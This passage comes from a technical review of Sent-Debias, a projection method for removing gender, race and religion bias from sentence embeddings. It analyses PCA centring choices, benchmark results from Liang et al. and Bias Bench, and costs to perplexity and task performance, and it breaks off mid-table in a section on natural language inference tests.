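The user chooses k, the number of directions to remove. Liang and colleagues do not state the value they used for their main results, but for ELMo they describe removing "the gender direction", which suggests k = 1. In *FairLangProc*, a Python package for measuring and reducing bias, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) describe one direction as the usual choice. One direction would probably be too few for the religion triples, since three centred vectors can span a plane.

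The fourth step is orthogonal projection, which subtracts from each new sentence vector its components along the k directions. The result is orthogonal to the bias subspace, but as with word vectors, two sentences can still be associated through the remaining directions. Liang and colleagues write that the result "therefore contains no bias", which follows only if bias means the component inside the subspace.

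### Why there is no equalize step

Hard-Debias also has an "equalize" step, which gives matched words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same vector outside the bias subspace. Sent-Debias skips this step because equalizing sentences would require finding all the matching pairs, and Liang and colleagues note that nobody could find every sentence containing "man" or "woman".

Omitting the equalizing step makes the later bias scores more informative, because equalizing guarantees equal distances by construction and Sent-Debias does not. After "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" lose their component in the subspace, they may still differ outside it, and one may still lie closer to sentences about careers.

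### Which mean should PCA subtract?

Before running PCA, the researcher has to centre the vectors by subtracting a mean, and the choice of mean can change which direction PCA finds. Hard-Debias subtracts each pair's own mean. The formula that Liang and colleagues print for Sent-Debias, their equation (3), instead subtracts the mean of each *group*:

V = PCA_k (all vectors w − μ_j), where μ_j is the mean of all the sentence vectors for group j

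For gender, this means subtracting the mean embedding of the male sentences from each male sentence's embedding, and doing the same for the female sentences. If the two groups differ by a constant amount, the subtraction removes exactly that difference.

To illustrate the problem, suppose the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents topic, and there are two pairs of sentences, each pair on a different topic.

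| Sentence | Original vector | After subtracting the group mean | After subtracting the pair mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, first topic | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Female, first topic | (−1, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Male, second topic | (1, −3, 0) | (0, −3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Female, second topic | (−1, −3, 0) | (0, −3, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |

The male mean is (1, 0, 0) and the female mean is (−1, 0, 0). Subtracting each group's mean from its sentences sets every first coordinate to zero, so only topic varies and PCA returns the topic axis, (0, 1, 0). Keeping more components would not help, because no variation in gender remains. The pair means are (0, 3, 0) and (0, −3, 0). Subtracting each pair's mean from its sentences removes the topics, and PCA returns the gender axis, (1, 0, 0).

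A new sentence has the vector x = (0.5, 2, 1). Its component is 2 along the candidate topic axis and 0.5 along the candidate gender axis.

- With group centring, x′ = (0.5, 2, 1) − 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.5, 0, 1). The sentence has lost its topic and kept its gender.
- With pair centring, x′ = (0.5, 2, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 1). The sentence has lost its gender and kept its topic.

In real data the difference between "he" and "she" sentences varies from pair to pair, so group centring would not delete all of it. To see what survives, write the two vectors of pair i as m_i + h_i and m_i − h_i, where m_i is the midpoint and h_i is half the difference. Let m̄ and h̄ be the averages of these over all pairs. PCA looks for the unit vector v that makes the sum of squared components as large as possible, and that sum is:

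- with pair centring, 2 Σ ⟨h_i, v⟩²
- with group centring, 2 Σ ⟨h_i − h̄, v⟩² + 2 Σ ⟨m_i − m̄, v⟩²

Group centring removes h̄, the part of the difference that all the pairs share and that the method is supposed to find. It also adds a second sum that measures how much the sentences differ in topic, length and style. Varied sentences make this sum larger, so the diversity that Liang and colleagues recommend would make the problem worse.

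Running PCA on the original vectors or on the male-minus-female differences can also fail. Standard PCA software subtracts the overall mean of its input. The four original vectors in the table have a mean of zero, so this step doesn't change them. They vary more along the topic axis than the gender axis, so k = 1 would remove topic instead of gender. The two differences in the example are both (2, 0, 0), so subtracting their mean leaves only zero vectors. Pair centring avoids this because each pair contributes two opposite vectors, whose mean is already zero.

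It is unclear which version produced the published results. The original article defines μ_j as a group's mean, and *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), a study of gender debiasing for text classification, reprints the formula with μ_j. But the original article's summary of the algorithm uses μ_i instead, which the article never defines. Elsewhere in that summary, i numbers the word and sentence tuples, so μ_i could be the mean of a tuple, as in Hard-Debias.

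Later researchers have mostly described the pair version. Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (*Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, 2024) describe Sent-Debias as PCA on the differences between the embeddings of original and swapped sentences. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (*Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, 2024) also apply PCA to the differences between gender-swapped inputs, and call one version of their method conceptually equivalent to Sent-Debias. Neither description documents what the 2020 experiments computed.

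The instructions that Liang and colleagues released with their code don't specify the centring either, and neither do those for Meade and colleagues' Bias Bench, which reuses parts of that code. Pair centring seems more likely because Sent-Debias extends Hard-Debias, but the published descriptions don't confirm it. Anyone reproducing the results should check the line of code that subtracts the mean rather than rely on the printed formula.

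A mismatch between an article and its code would not be unusual here. Hard-Debias has one, according to a comment in the source code of Responsibly, a Python toolkit for auditing bias. The article by Bolukbasi and colleagues describes PCA on the ten difference vectors, but their released code centres each pair on its midpoint, and Responsibly follows the code.

### Effects on gender scores

Liang and colleagues measured gender bias with six SEAT tests. Three of them represent men and women by first names, and three by terms such as "he" and "sister". These are the effect sizes for BERT:

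| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family, names | 0.477 | −0.096 |
| Career and family, terms | 0.108 | −0.437 |
| Mathematics and arts, terms | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Mathematics and arts, names | 0.254 | 0.194 |
| Science and arts, terms | 0.399 | −0.075 |
| Science and arts, names | 0.636 | 0.540 |
| Average, ignoring signs | 0.354 | 0.256 |

The average fell by 28%, and five of the six scores moved towards zero. The exception was the association of career and family with gender terms, which reversed and became four times as strong, while their association with names almost disappeared. One would expect the method to do at least as well on terms as on names, because nine of the ten word pairs used to estimate the subspace are gender terms.

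The team also applied Sent-Debias to ELMo and to three versions of BERT, each fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for a different task. The tasks were SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative; CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical; and QNLI, whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The averages below, except those for the original BERT, come from averaging the published scores.

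| Encoder | Scores that moved towards zero | Average size before | Average size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 of 6 | 0.354 | 0.256 |
| BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 | 3 of 6 | 0.291 | 0.212 |
| BERT fine-tuned on CoLA | 2 of 6 | 0.181 | 0.218 |
| BERT fine-tuned on QNLI | 4 of 6 | 0.365 | 0.322 |
| ELMo | 4 of 6 | 0.345 | 0.333 |

Eighteen of the 30 scores moved towards zero. Liang and colleagues correctly call this a majority, but it is a small one. A fair coin lands heads at least 18 times in 30 tosses about 18% of the time. The average for ELMo hardly changed, and the average for the CoLA version rose.

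Some of the 18 improvements are also questionable. In the model fine-tuned on SST-2, the test of mathematics and arts with names gave 1.153, a strong stereotype. Sent-Debias changed it to −0.755, which is closer to zero but still a sizeable association in the opposite direction. This one test accounts for most of the fall in the SST-2 average. In the QNLI version, the test of science and arts with terms went from −0.087 to 0.716, so the method introduced a stereotype where there had been almost none.

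These numbers also need some caution because SEAT effect sizes do not measure how large the underlying differences in cosine are, and Liang and colleagues do not report those differences. The article also gives inconsistent values for the original BERT on the test of mathematics and arts with terms, with 0.253 in the results table and 0.542 in the text.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Liang and colleagues compared the average effect size for BERT with three alternatives:

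| Method | Average size of effect |
|---|---|
| BERT, unaltered | 0.354 |
| Average of debiased FastText word vectors | 0.565 |
| Average of debiased BERT word vectors | 0.861 |
| Subspace estimated from simple templates | 0.298 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.256 |

They conclude from the second and third rows that debiasing the words is not enough to debias a sentence. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of debiasing. FastText is a different model from BERT, and averaging BERT's word vectors gives a different sentence vector from the pooled output. Without the scores of these two averages before debiasing, we cannot tell whether word-level debiasing made them better or worse.

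The fourth row is a fairer comparison, because it changes only the sentences used to estimate the subspace. Simple templates gave a little over half the improvement that natural sentences did (0.056 versus 0.098). Natural sentences did better even though SEAT's test sentences are simple templates, which should have favoured the template-based subspace. Still, a gap of 0.042 averaged over six noisy tests is small.

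The team also used t-SNE to plot average vectors for several concepts in two dimensions. Before debiasing, "science" and "technology" lay closer to "man", and "literature" and "art" closer to "woman". Afterwards, each concept's distances to the two words were more nearly equal. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but can distort longer distances, so the plots illustrate the result but add little evidence for it.

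### Effects on religion scores

For religion, Liang and colleagues used MAC, which has a target of 1. Sent-Debias moved all three reported scores towards that target. The score rose from 0.035 to 0.379 for the original BERT and from 0.243 to 0.757 for the version fine-tuned on CoLA, and fell from 1.200 to 1.000 for the SST-2 version. They did not report religion scores for the QNLI version or ELMo.

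Fine-tuning on SST-2 raised MAC from 0.035 to 1.200, which is an improvement by the article's definition because 1.200 is much closer to the target. The article nevertheless treats the increase as a sign that fine-tuning can amplify bias.

The change for the original BERT also raises a question about what the projection removed. The MAC of 0.035 before the projection implies an average cosine of 0.965, compared with 0.621 afterward. Nearly all the vectors therefore pointed the same way before the projection, which fits the narrow cone that Yadav describes in other encoders.

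Projection cannot move two points further apart, and this limits how long the projected vectors can be. Two vectors of length L with a cosine distance of 0.035 have a squared distance of 2 × 0.035 × L² = 0.07L². If projection leaves both with length ℓ and a cosine distance of 0.379, their squared distance is 0.758ℓ². This cannot exceed 0.07L², so ℓ is at most about 0.3L.

If the scores are ordinary average cosine distances and the vectors have similar lengths, the projection removed roughly 70% of each vector's length. That is far more than removing religion alone should take away, probably because the removed directions overlapped with a large component that all of BERT's sentence vectors share. If so, MAC improved because sentence vectors in general became less similar. MAC also doesn't measure whether the three religions' associations became more equal.

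### Do more sentences and more sources help?

Two experiments tested whether the method needs many varied sentences. In the first, Liang and colleagues divided 13,750 sentence templates from WikiText-2 into five parts of 2,750. For each combination of parts, they estimated a gender subspace, removed it from a fine-tuned BERT, and averaged the absolute values of the six SEAT scores.

With the SST-2 version of BERT, the average effect size tended to fall as the number of templates grew, while with the QNLI version it fell at first and then levelled off. Results also varied less between larger combinations, which Liang and colleagues interpret as greater stability.

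Part of this stability comes from the design. The five single parts share no templates, but any two combinations of four parts have three parts in common. Only one combination contains all five, so its results cannot vary. The variation would therefore shrink as the combinations grew even if extra templates did not improve the estimate. This overlap does not explain the fall in the average effect size.

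In the second experiment, the team kept the total at 1,080 templates and drew them in equal numbers from one, two, three or four sources (Reddit, film reviews, POM and WikiText-2). The average effect size tended to fall as the number of sources rose, and with the QNLI version the results also varied less. Because the number of templates stayed constant, this is useful evidence that more varied sources improve debiasing. But again there is only one way to choose all four sources, so the apparent stability of the results with four sources means little.

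Some current software leaves out the natural sentences. The SentDebias class in the package by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues takes a model, its tokenizer, a list of word pairs and the number of components, but no collection of text. Their example uses three pairs (he/she, his/hers and monk/nun) and one component. Results from this class may therefore provide little evidence about the method that Liang and colleagues tested, despite the shared name.

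### Effects on task performance

Liang and colleagues checked whether the debiased vectors were still useful by training a linear classifier on them for each task. This mattered because a projection that removed all information from the vectors would also remove all bias.

| Task | BERT before | BERT after | ELMo before | ELMo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.7 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
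| CoLA (grammar) | 57.6 | 55.4 | 39.1 | 37.1 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 91.3 | 90.6 | not tested | not tested |

Liang and colleagues describe the losses as small, which is fair for QNLI. For SST-2, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 10.9%, so the debiased BERT made about half as many mistakes again. (CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, so they do not translate into error rates.)

They suggest a different reason for the loss on each single-sentence task. Grammar judgments may suffer because the vector no longer shows whether a pronoun matches the rest of the sentence. In sentiment datasets, the correct labels correlate with gender, so a classifier can gain some accuracy by using gender. Losing that accuracy would be a sign that the debiasing worked, but the overall score doesn't show whether the loss came from this or from accidental damage to other information. It would help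 to know whether the new errors occur mostly in reviews that mention men or women.

Some of the difference could also be chance. The instructions released with the code are to fine-tune two separate copies of BERT for each task, one with debiasing and one without, so the comparison is between two training runs, not between one model's vectors before and after subtraction. Kenneweg and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same fine-tuning could differ by up to 5% because of randomness in the graphics card's computations. Their training sets were small, so other experiments may vary less. But Liang and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, and a loss of 0.7 or even 3.6 points is hard to interpret without knowing the spread between runs. The same applies to the fine-tuned models' SEAT scores.

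### Sentences that are about a group

Liang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, that some sentences should keep their gender information. "I am a doctor" is neutral, so its vector should not lean towards either gender, but "She gave birth to me" is about a woman, and an encoder that removes this information loses part of the meaning.

Hard-Debias handles such exceptions with a list of gender-specific words, but a comparable list of sentences would be endless. Sent-Debias therefore changes the embedding of every sentence. *Bias Score*, a paper on estimating gender bias in sentences, describes this as a general difficulty in work on sentence embeddings, where researchers debiased all sentences because they could not recognize the neutral ones.

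The effects of the projection depend on the application. An employer may want a recruitment system to represent "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse" by nearly the same vector. In a library catalogue, a reader who searches for novels by women would get worse results, because the projection brings the query closer to one for novels by men. Someone looking for a synagogue has a similar problem if the system has removed the difference between synagogues and mosques. A rule that classifies sentences as neutral or not would therefore be insufficient, because one system may need the gender information in a sentence while another does not.

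For systems that compare two kinds of text, there is a partial solution. Let c′ be the projected vector of a job advertisement and y the original vector of a CV. Because c′ has no component in the removed subspace, the component of y in that subspace adds nothing to their inner product:

⟨c′, y⟩ = ⟨c′, y′⟩

Suppose c′ = (0, 2, 1) and y = (0.5, 1, 1), where the first coordinate is gender. The inner product is 3 whether or not we remove the first coordinate of y to get y′. The system could therefore project only the advertisements and leave the CVs intact for other uses. Cosines would change somewhat, because y is longer than y′, but the gender component would no longer favour one sex through the inner product. This does not help with tasks such as sentiment classification, where the classifier receives a single vector.

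### Fine-tuning moves the subspace

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's parameters and the direction that represents gender, so a subspace estimated from the original BERT may be wrong for a fine-tuned version. Liang and colleagues re-estimated the subspace after each round of fine-tuning and applied the projection just before the final classification layer.

If fine-tuning rotates the gender direction by an angle θ, removing the direction estimated beforehand leaves a fraction sin θ of the gender component. A rotation of 10 degrees leaves 17% of it, and a rotation of 30 degrees leaves half.

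Each new estimate requires running the encoder on the matched sentences again, which takes more compute for larger models. Liang and colleagues leave open whether a method could still work after fine-tuning without a new estimate, or could update the old one with little compute. They also warn that even a successfully debiased model can learn new biases from the data used to fine-tune it further.

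## The Bias Bench comparison on gender, race and religion

Liang and colleagues tested Sent-Debias mostly on gender, briefly on religion and not at all on race. Meade and colleagues covered all three in a 2022 survey and released their code as Bias Bench. They applied five debiasing techniques to BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and measured the results with SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They used small versions of these models (BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and the small GPT-2 about 124 million), so their results describe small models. Later researchers ran similar tests on much larger models, such as LLaMA and Aya.

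### The five techniques

Two of the techniques are projections: Sent-Debias and INLP, which trains classifiers to recognise the attribute and removes the directions they use. The other three work differently:

- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model further on Wikipedia text in which group words have been swapped, so that "he grabbed the syringe" also appears as "she grabbed the syringe".
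- Dropout trains the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text while randomly switching off more of the network than usual, in the hope of disrupting unwanted associations between words.
- Self-Debias, from *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021), prompts the model to produce discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt encourages.

Self-Debias changes only the model's word predictions. It leaves the vectors alone, so SEAT cannot evaluate it.

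Meade and colleagues estimated the subspaces for Sent-Debias using sentences from 2.5% of English Wikipedia. They swapped the bias-attribute words and averaged each sentence's final token vectors. The gender list has 57 pairs, such as actor/actress, and the religion list has the six triples that Liang and colleagues used. The race list also has six triples, but they contain only ten different words, and three of them (africa/america/asia, africa/america/china and africa/europe/asia) consist of place names.

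Meade and colleagues define the subspace as the first K principal components but do not state K. Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, say the usual practice, which Liang and colleagues also follow, is to remove only the first component. For more than two groups, Manzini and colleagues suggested choosing the number of components based on how much variance each explains.

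### SEAT results

The table shows the average absolute SEAT effect size across six tests for gender, seven for race and four for religion, with zero as the target.

| Category | Model | Original | Sent-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 |
| Gender | ALBERT | 0.623 | 0.352 | 0.345 |
| Gender | RoBERTa | 0.940 | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.119 |
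| Race | BERT | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.639 |
| Race | ALBERT | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.574 |
| Race | RoBERTa | 0.307 | 0.273 | 0.316 |
| Race | GPT-2 | 0.448 | 0.421 | 0.447 |
| Religion | BERT | 0.492 | 0.439 | 0.460 |
| Religion | ALBERT | 0.431 | 0.241 | 0.357 |
| Religion | RoBERTa | 0.127 | 0.271 | 0.246 |
| Religion | GPT-2 | 0.376 | 0.547 | 0.375 |

Sent-Debias reduced the gender average by 30% in BERT and by 43% in ALBERT. (BERT's starting value of 0.620 is well above the 0.354 that Liang and colleagues reported for the same six tests, probably because they used BERT's pooled output instead of an average over tokens.) GPT-2's gender average more than doubled, but this is hard to interpret because GPT-2 had shown no significant gender bias on SEAT before debiasing.

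Even BERT's improvement on gender was uneven. Scores fell on all four tests that had shown a significant stereotype, for example from 0.931 to 0.350 for career and family with names. Scores on the other two tests ended further from zero, in the direction opposite the stereotype, for example going from −0.124 to −0.626 for mathematics and arts with gender terms.

The projection had almost no effect on BERT's race scores, and none of the seven changed by more than 0.026. GPT-2's average race score also changed little, but because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. One of its race effects fell from 1.060 to 0.403, while another rose from 0.431 to 0.922.

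BERT's religion average fell by 0.053, but about four-fifths of that came from the two tests comparing Christian with Jewish terms, which had found no significant bias before debiasing. The two tests comparing Christian with Muslim terms had found strong associations of Christianity with pleasant words and Islam with unpleasant ones, and Sent-Debias reduced their effect sizes only from 0.744 to 0.728 and from 1.009 to 0.985. In GPT-2, all four religion effects moved further from zero.

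### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs results

These two benchmarks report a stereotype score, with a target of 50%.

| Category | Model | StereoSet: original | Sent-Debias | INLP | CrowS-Pairs: original | Sent-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | 60.28 | 59.37 | 57.25 | 57.25 | 52.29 | 51.15 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 62.65 | 56.05 | 60.17 | 56.87 | 56.11 | 53.44 |
| Race | BERT | 57.03 | 57.78 | 57.29 | 62.33 | 62.72 | 67.96 |
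| Race | GPT-2 | 58.90 | 56.43 | 58.96 | 59.69 | 55.43 | 59.69 |
| Religion | BERT | 59.70 | 58.73 | 60.31 | 62.86 | 63.81 | 60.95 |
| Religion | GPT-2 | 63.26 | 59.62 | 63.95 | 62.86 | 35.24 | 61.90 |

Many of these differences are small. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) lists 262 CrowS-Pairs items for gender, 516 for race and 105 for religion. GPT-2's gender improvement from 56.87 to 56.11 therefore corresponds to a difference of two sentence pairs, and BERT's rise on religion from 62.86 to 63.81 corresponds to a difference of one.

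Four models and three benchmarks give twelve comparisons per category. Sent-Debias moved the score closer to its target in ten of the twelve for gender, six for race and seven for religion. INLP did so in ten, five and seven. Both methods usually improved the gender scores, but they improved the race and religion scores only about half the time. These counts ignore the size of each change, and the comparisons are not independent.

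Each category has exceptions. Sent-Debias improved GPT-2's race scores on both benchmarks and all four models' religion scores on StereoSet. Race did worst on StereoSet, where the score moved further from 50% in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa.

Self-Debias gave more consistent results. On race, it lowered BERT's StereoSet score from 57.03 to 54.30 and its CrowS-Pairs score from 62.33 to 56.70, and it improved both of BERT's religion scores. Meade and colleagues judged it the strongest of the five techniques, but it has no SEAT result, so this judgment shows only that it changed word predictions in the desired direction.

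### When a lower score is not a better one

Sent-Debias lowered GPT-2's religion score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.86% to 35.24%, where the target is 50%. The score went from 12.86 points above the target to 14.76 points below it, so the model's new bias toward anti-stereotypical sentences is larger than its original bias toward stereotypical ones. Meade and colleagues report the change in their table as a worsening of 1.90 points.

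They suspect that results on this benchmark vary so much because it is small. GPT-2 preferred the stereotype in 66 of the 105 pairs before the projection and 37 afterwards. A model with no preference would score that low only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the new score. ALBERT and RoBERTa also overshot, falling from 60.00 to 25.71 and 40.95 respectively. But 105 pairs are a poor basis for general conclusions about religious stereotypes.

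The way GPT-2 predicts words suggests how a projection could flip so many pairs at once. GPT-2 scores each possible next token w by taking the inner product of its final vector h with a stored vector u for that token. If the projection removes one direction v from h, the new score is

⟨u, h′⟩ = ⟨u, h⟩ − ⟨h, v⟩⟨u, v⟩

Suppose that ⟨h, v⟩ is about 10 in almost every sentence, because all the final vectors share a large component along v. If ⟨u, v⟩ is 0.1 for "mosque" and −0.1 for "church", the projection lowers the score of "mosque" by 1 and raises that of "church" by 1. This multiplies the odds of "church" over "mosque" by e², or about 7.4, whatever the sentence is about. The model's preference between the two sentences could then reverse in many CrowS-Pairs items at once, although the model has learned nothing about fairness. Meade and colleagues did not test this explanation.

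### When a worse language model looks less biased

On StereoSet, Sent-Debias produced the largest gender improvement for GPT-2, from 62.65 to 56.05. It also did the most damage to GPT-2's ability to predict ordinary text. Meade and colleagues measured this ability by perplexity on a tenth of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_T to the T tokens that actually occur, then

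perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T]

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a text. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, so the team measured it with pseudo-perplexity, a variant that hides each token in turn.

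| Gender debiasing | BERT: pseudo-perplexity | BERT: language-modelling score | GPT-2: perplexity | GPT-2: language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 84.17 | 30.2 | 91.01 |
| CDA | 4.1 | 83.08 | 35.3 | 90.36 |
| Dropout | 4.2 | 83.04 | 37.4 | 90.40 |
| INLP | 6.2 | 80.63 | 42.5 | 91.62 |
| Self-Debias | 5.5 | 84.09 | 31.9 | 89.07 |
| Sent-Debias | 4.5 | 84.20 | 65.5 | 87.43 |

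Sent-Debias raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5. Damage that makes a model's choices more random will tend to move its stereotype score towards the target of 50%, because random choices also give a score of 50%.

A rough calculation suggests that this damage could explain only a small part of the improvement. Suppose the damage replaces a fraction r of the model's choices with coin tosses. A stereotype score of s then becomes 50 + (1 − r)(s − 50), and the language-modelling score shrinks towards 50 in the same way. Lowering the stereotype score from 62.65 to 56.05 would require an r of about 0.52, which would also lower the language-modelling score to about 70. The language-modelling score only fell to 87.43, which corresponds to an r of 0.09, and that would lower the stereotype score only to about 61.5.

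By this calculation, randomness accounts for roughly one of the 6.6 points. Its true share could be larger, because telling "soft" from "determined" is a finer judgment than telling either from "fish", and damage may affect fine judgments first. The scores do not show how much bias the projection removed.

StereoSet's combined score, icat, does not reveal the problem. For GPT-2 it rises from about 68 to 77, because the stereotype score improved more than the language-modelling score fell. Perplexity is a more demanding test because it depends on the probability of every token, not just on whether a sensible word is more probable than an absurd one.

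Sent-Debias also damaged GPT-2's language modeling when it removed the religion or race subspace. Xie and Lukasiewicz repeated the perplexity test on GPT-2 and found that perplexity rose from 32.7 to 60.2 for religion, but only to 37.8 for race. GPT-2's better religion score on StereoSet should therefore be read with the same caution as its gender score, while its improvements on race are more credible.

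When used to remove gender bias from BERT, Sent-Debias barely affected language modelling, while INLP harmed it. INLP also reduced gender bias more, probably because it removes far more of the embedding space. Meade and colleagues trained 80 successive classifiers for BERT but only 10 for GPT-2, where using more proved unstable.

### Performance after fine-tuning

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Debiasing made little difference to the average scores:

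| Model | Original | Sent-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.74 | 77.81 | 76.76 |
| ALBERT | 79.10 | 78.46 | 79.82 |
| RoBERTa | 81.28 | 81.40 | 81.22 |
| GPT-2 | 73.01 | 72.63 | 73.06 |

The two losses that look largest for BERT and GPT-2 come from one task, WNLI, a tiny set of pronoun puzzles. BERT's WNLI score dropped from 43.66 to 32.86 with INLP, while its other eight scores rose slightly on average. GPT-2's small loss with Sent-Debias also disappears when WNLI is excluded.

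Meade and colleagues found that Sent-Debias lowered BERT's score on film-review sentiment by only 0.26 points, averaged over three training runs. This is more encouraging than the 3.6-point drop that Liang and colleagues reported earlier.

GPT-2 with Sent-Debias did nearly as well as the original model on GLUE, even though its perplexity had doubled. Meade and colleagues offer two conjectures about why. The techniques may not damage the vectors badly enough to matter, and fine-tuning may help the model relearn whatever it needs for the task. One could test the second conjecture by keeping the debiased encoder fixed and training only a classifier on top of it.

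If fine-tuning restores useful information, it might also restore gender associations. The study measured bias before fine-tuning and task performance afterwards, so it does not show whether any single model was both less biased and equally useful.

### Why might race and religion respond less than gender?

BERT's SEAT score started at 0.620 for both race and gender, so having less bias to remove can't explain its result for race.

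Race and religion associations can be reduced, at least in GPT-2 and as measured by SEAT. CDA lowered GPT-2's average SEAT effect from 0.448 to 0.139 for race and from 0.376 to 0.138 for religion. Dropout, which uses no word lists, lowered them to 0.162 and 0.134. Since the two techniques gave such similar results, the further training on Wikipedia probably caused most of the reduction, and CDA's word swapping little of it. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the projections find their directions rather than in the associations themselves.

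Xie and Lukasiewicz, who trained models on swapped text, also had less success with race and religion than with gender. They suggest that the word lists for race and religion are too short and contain too many ambiguous words. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) found no method that significantly improved SEAT scores for race or religion. They also blame words with several meanings, such as "Christian", which is also a first name. Neither team tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with better lists.

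For gender, experiments indicate that the choice of words matters. Yifei and colleagues compared several lists and removed words whose vectors lay far from the rest. Using fewer words often worked better, although very short lists worked worse. Their best combination of words and text reduced BERT's gender average from 0.620 to 0.311. They selected it by its SEAT score, so that figure probably overstates the improvement slightly. Although their method shrinks the bias directions instead of deleting them, it also had little effect on race, where the average fell only to 0.577.

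Ambiguous words are a less convincing explanation for the religion results. "Synagogue" and "imam" have few other meanings, and 14 of the 18 religious terms in the SEAT tests also appear in the list used to estimate the subspace. If the quality of the words were the main problem, Sent-Debias should have done well on these tests.

Three of the seven SEAT race tests represent Black and white Americans by first names, but the word list used to compute the race subspace contains no names. This may explain why Sent-Debias changed those three scores by at most 0.004 in BERT. It changed the scores on two tests that use group terms by 0.018 and 0.026, which fits this explanation, but these changes are also tiny. Nobody has tested whether adding names to the list would help.

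The number of directions removed is another possible explanation, since Manzini and colleagues found that removing a second direction helped with religion in word vectors. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) also used two directions for religion in GloVe and one for gender. BERT's religion results would fit removing a single direction that separates Jewish terms from Christian and Muslim ones, since the Christian–Muslim gap barely changed. This is a conjecture, because Meade and colleagues did not compare different numbers of directions.

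A short list also makes PCA vulnerable to unusual entries. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) reports a test with 25 word pairs in which the first component mostly reflected two of them. When those two were removed, it represented the other 23 better. One odd entry has even more influence in a list of six triples, and half of the race triples concern geography. The test demonstrates the general weakness, but not that it affected the Bias Bench results.

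Later work on larger models makes it more likely that race occupies a subspace that could be removed. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) used a trained search instead of PCA and found a subspace that strongly represents race in versions of Gemma and LLaMA, even when an applicant's profile did not mention race. BERT may differ from these models, but the result is a reason to try a better search before concluding that BERT has no such subspace.

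## Projecting inside the network: tests on natural language inference

The Bias Bench results don't show whether a debiased model treats men and women more equally after fine-tuning for a task. Several teams have tested this with natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relation between them. The premise may entail the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradict it, or do neither, which is labeled neutral.

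"The doctor prepared a pie" neither entails nor contradicts "The woman prepared a pie", because the doctor could be of either sex, so the correct label is "neutral". A model that predicts "contradiction" apparently treats doctors as men.

### Two million neutral pairs

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues generated about two million pairs of this kind. The premise names one of 164 occupations, the hypothesis replaces it with a word such as "man" or "lady", and the rest of the sentence stays the same. The right answer is always "neutral". The team trained NLI models on SNLI, a standard set of human-written sentence pairs, with vectors from GloVe, ELMo or BERT.

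The models classified 87% to 90% of ordinary SNLI pairs correctly, but predicted "neutral" for only about 40% of the occupation pairs. With GloVe, the model predicted that "The driver owns a cabinet" entails "The man owns a cabinet" and contradicts "The woman owns a cabinet".

For nationality and religion, the premise contains a positive or negative adjective ("The evil person crashed a car"), and the hypothesis names a group ("The French person crashed a car").

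In *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) point out that counting neutral answers treats every error as bias. A model that finds a contradiction between "The driver owns a truck" and "The man owns a truck" is wrong, but its error runs against the stereotype. They trained versions of BERT on varying mixtures of stereotyped and other errors. The share of non-neutral answers barely tracked the share of stereotyped errors (a correlation of −0.263), while a score that counts only stereotyped errors tracked it almost perfectly (0.999). The training data always contained the same number of errors, so a score that counts every error had little chance of doing well. Still, a rise in neutral answers could come partly from fewer ordinary mistakes.

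### Which layer to project

Dev and colleagues used the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" as a one-dimensional gender subspace. For religion, they ran PCA on eight words (atheist, baptist, catholic, christian, hindu, methodist, protestant and shia) and kept two components. Five of the eight words refer to Christians, so the subspace may partly reflect differences among Christian groups. For nationality, they kept one component from eight words such as "french" and "korean". The test sentences used other nationalities and religions.

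The table shows the percentage of test pairs for which the model gave "neutral" a probability above 0.7, before and after projection. The second column is a control in which the team removed random directions instead of the gender direction.

| Projected vectors | Gender | Gender, random direction | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
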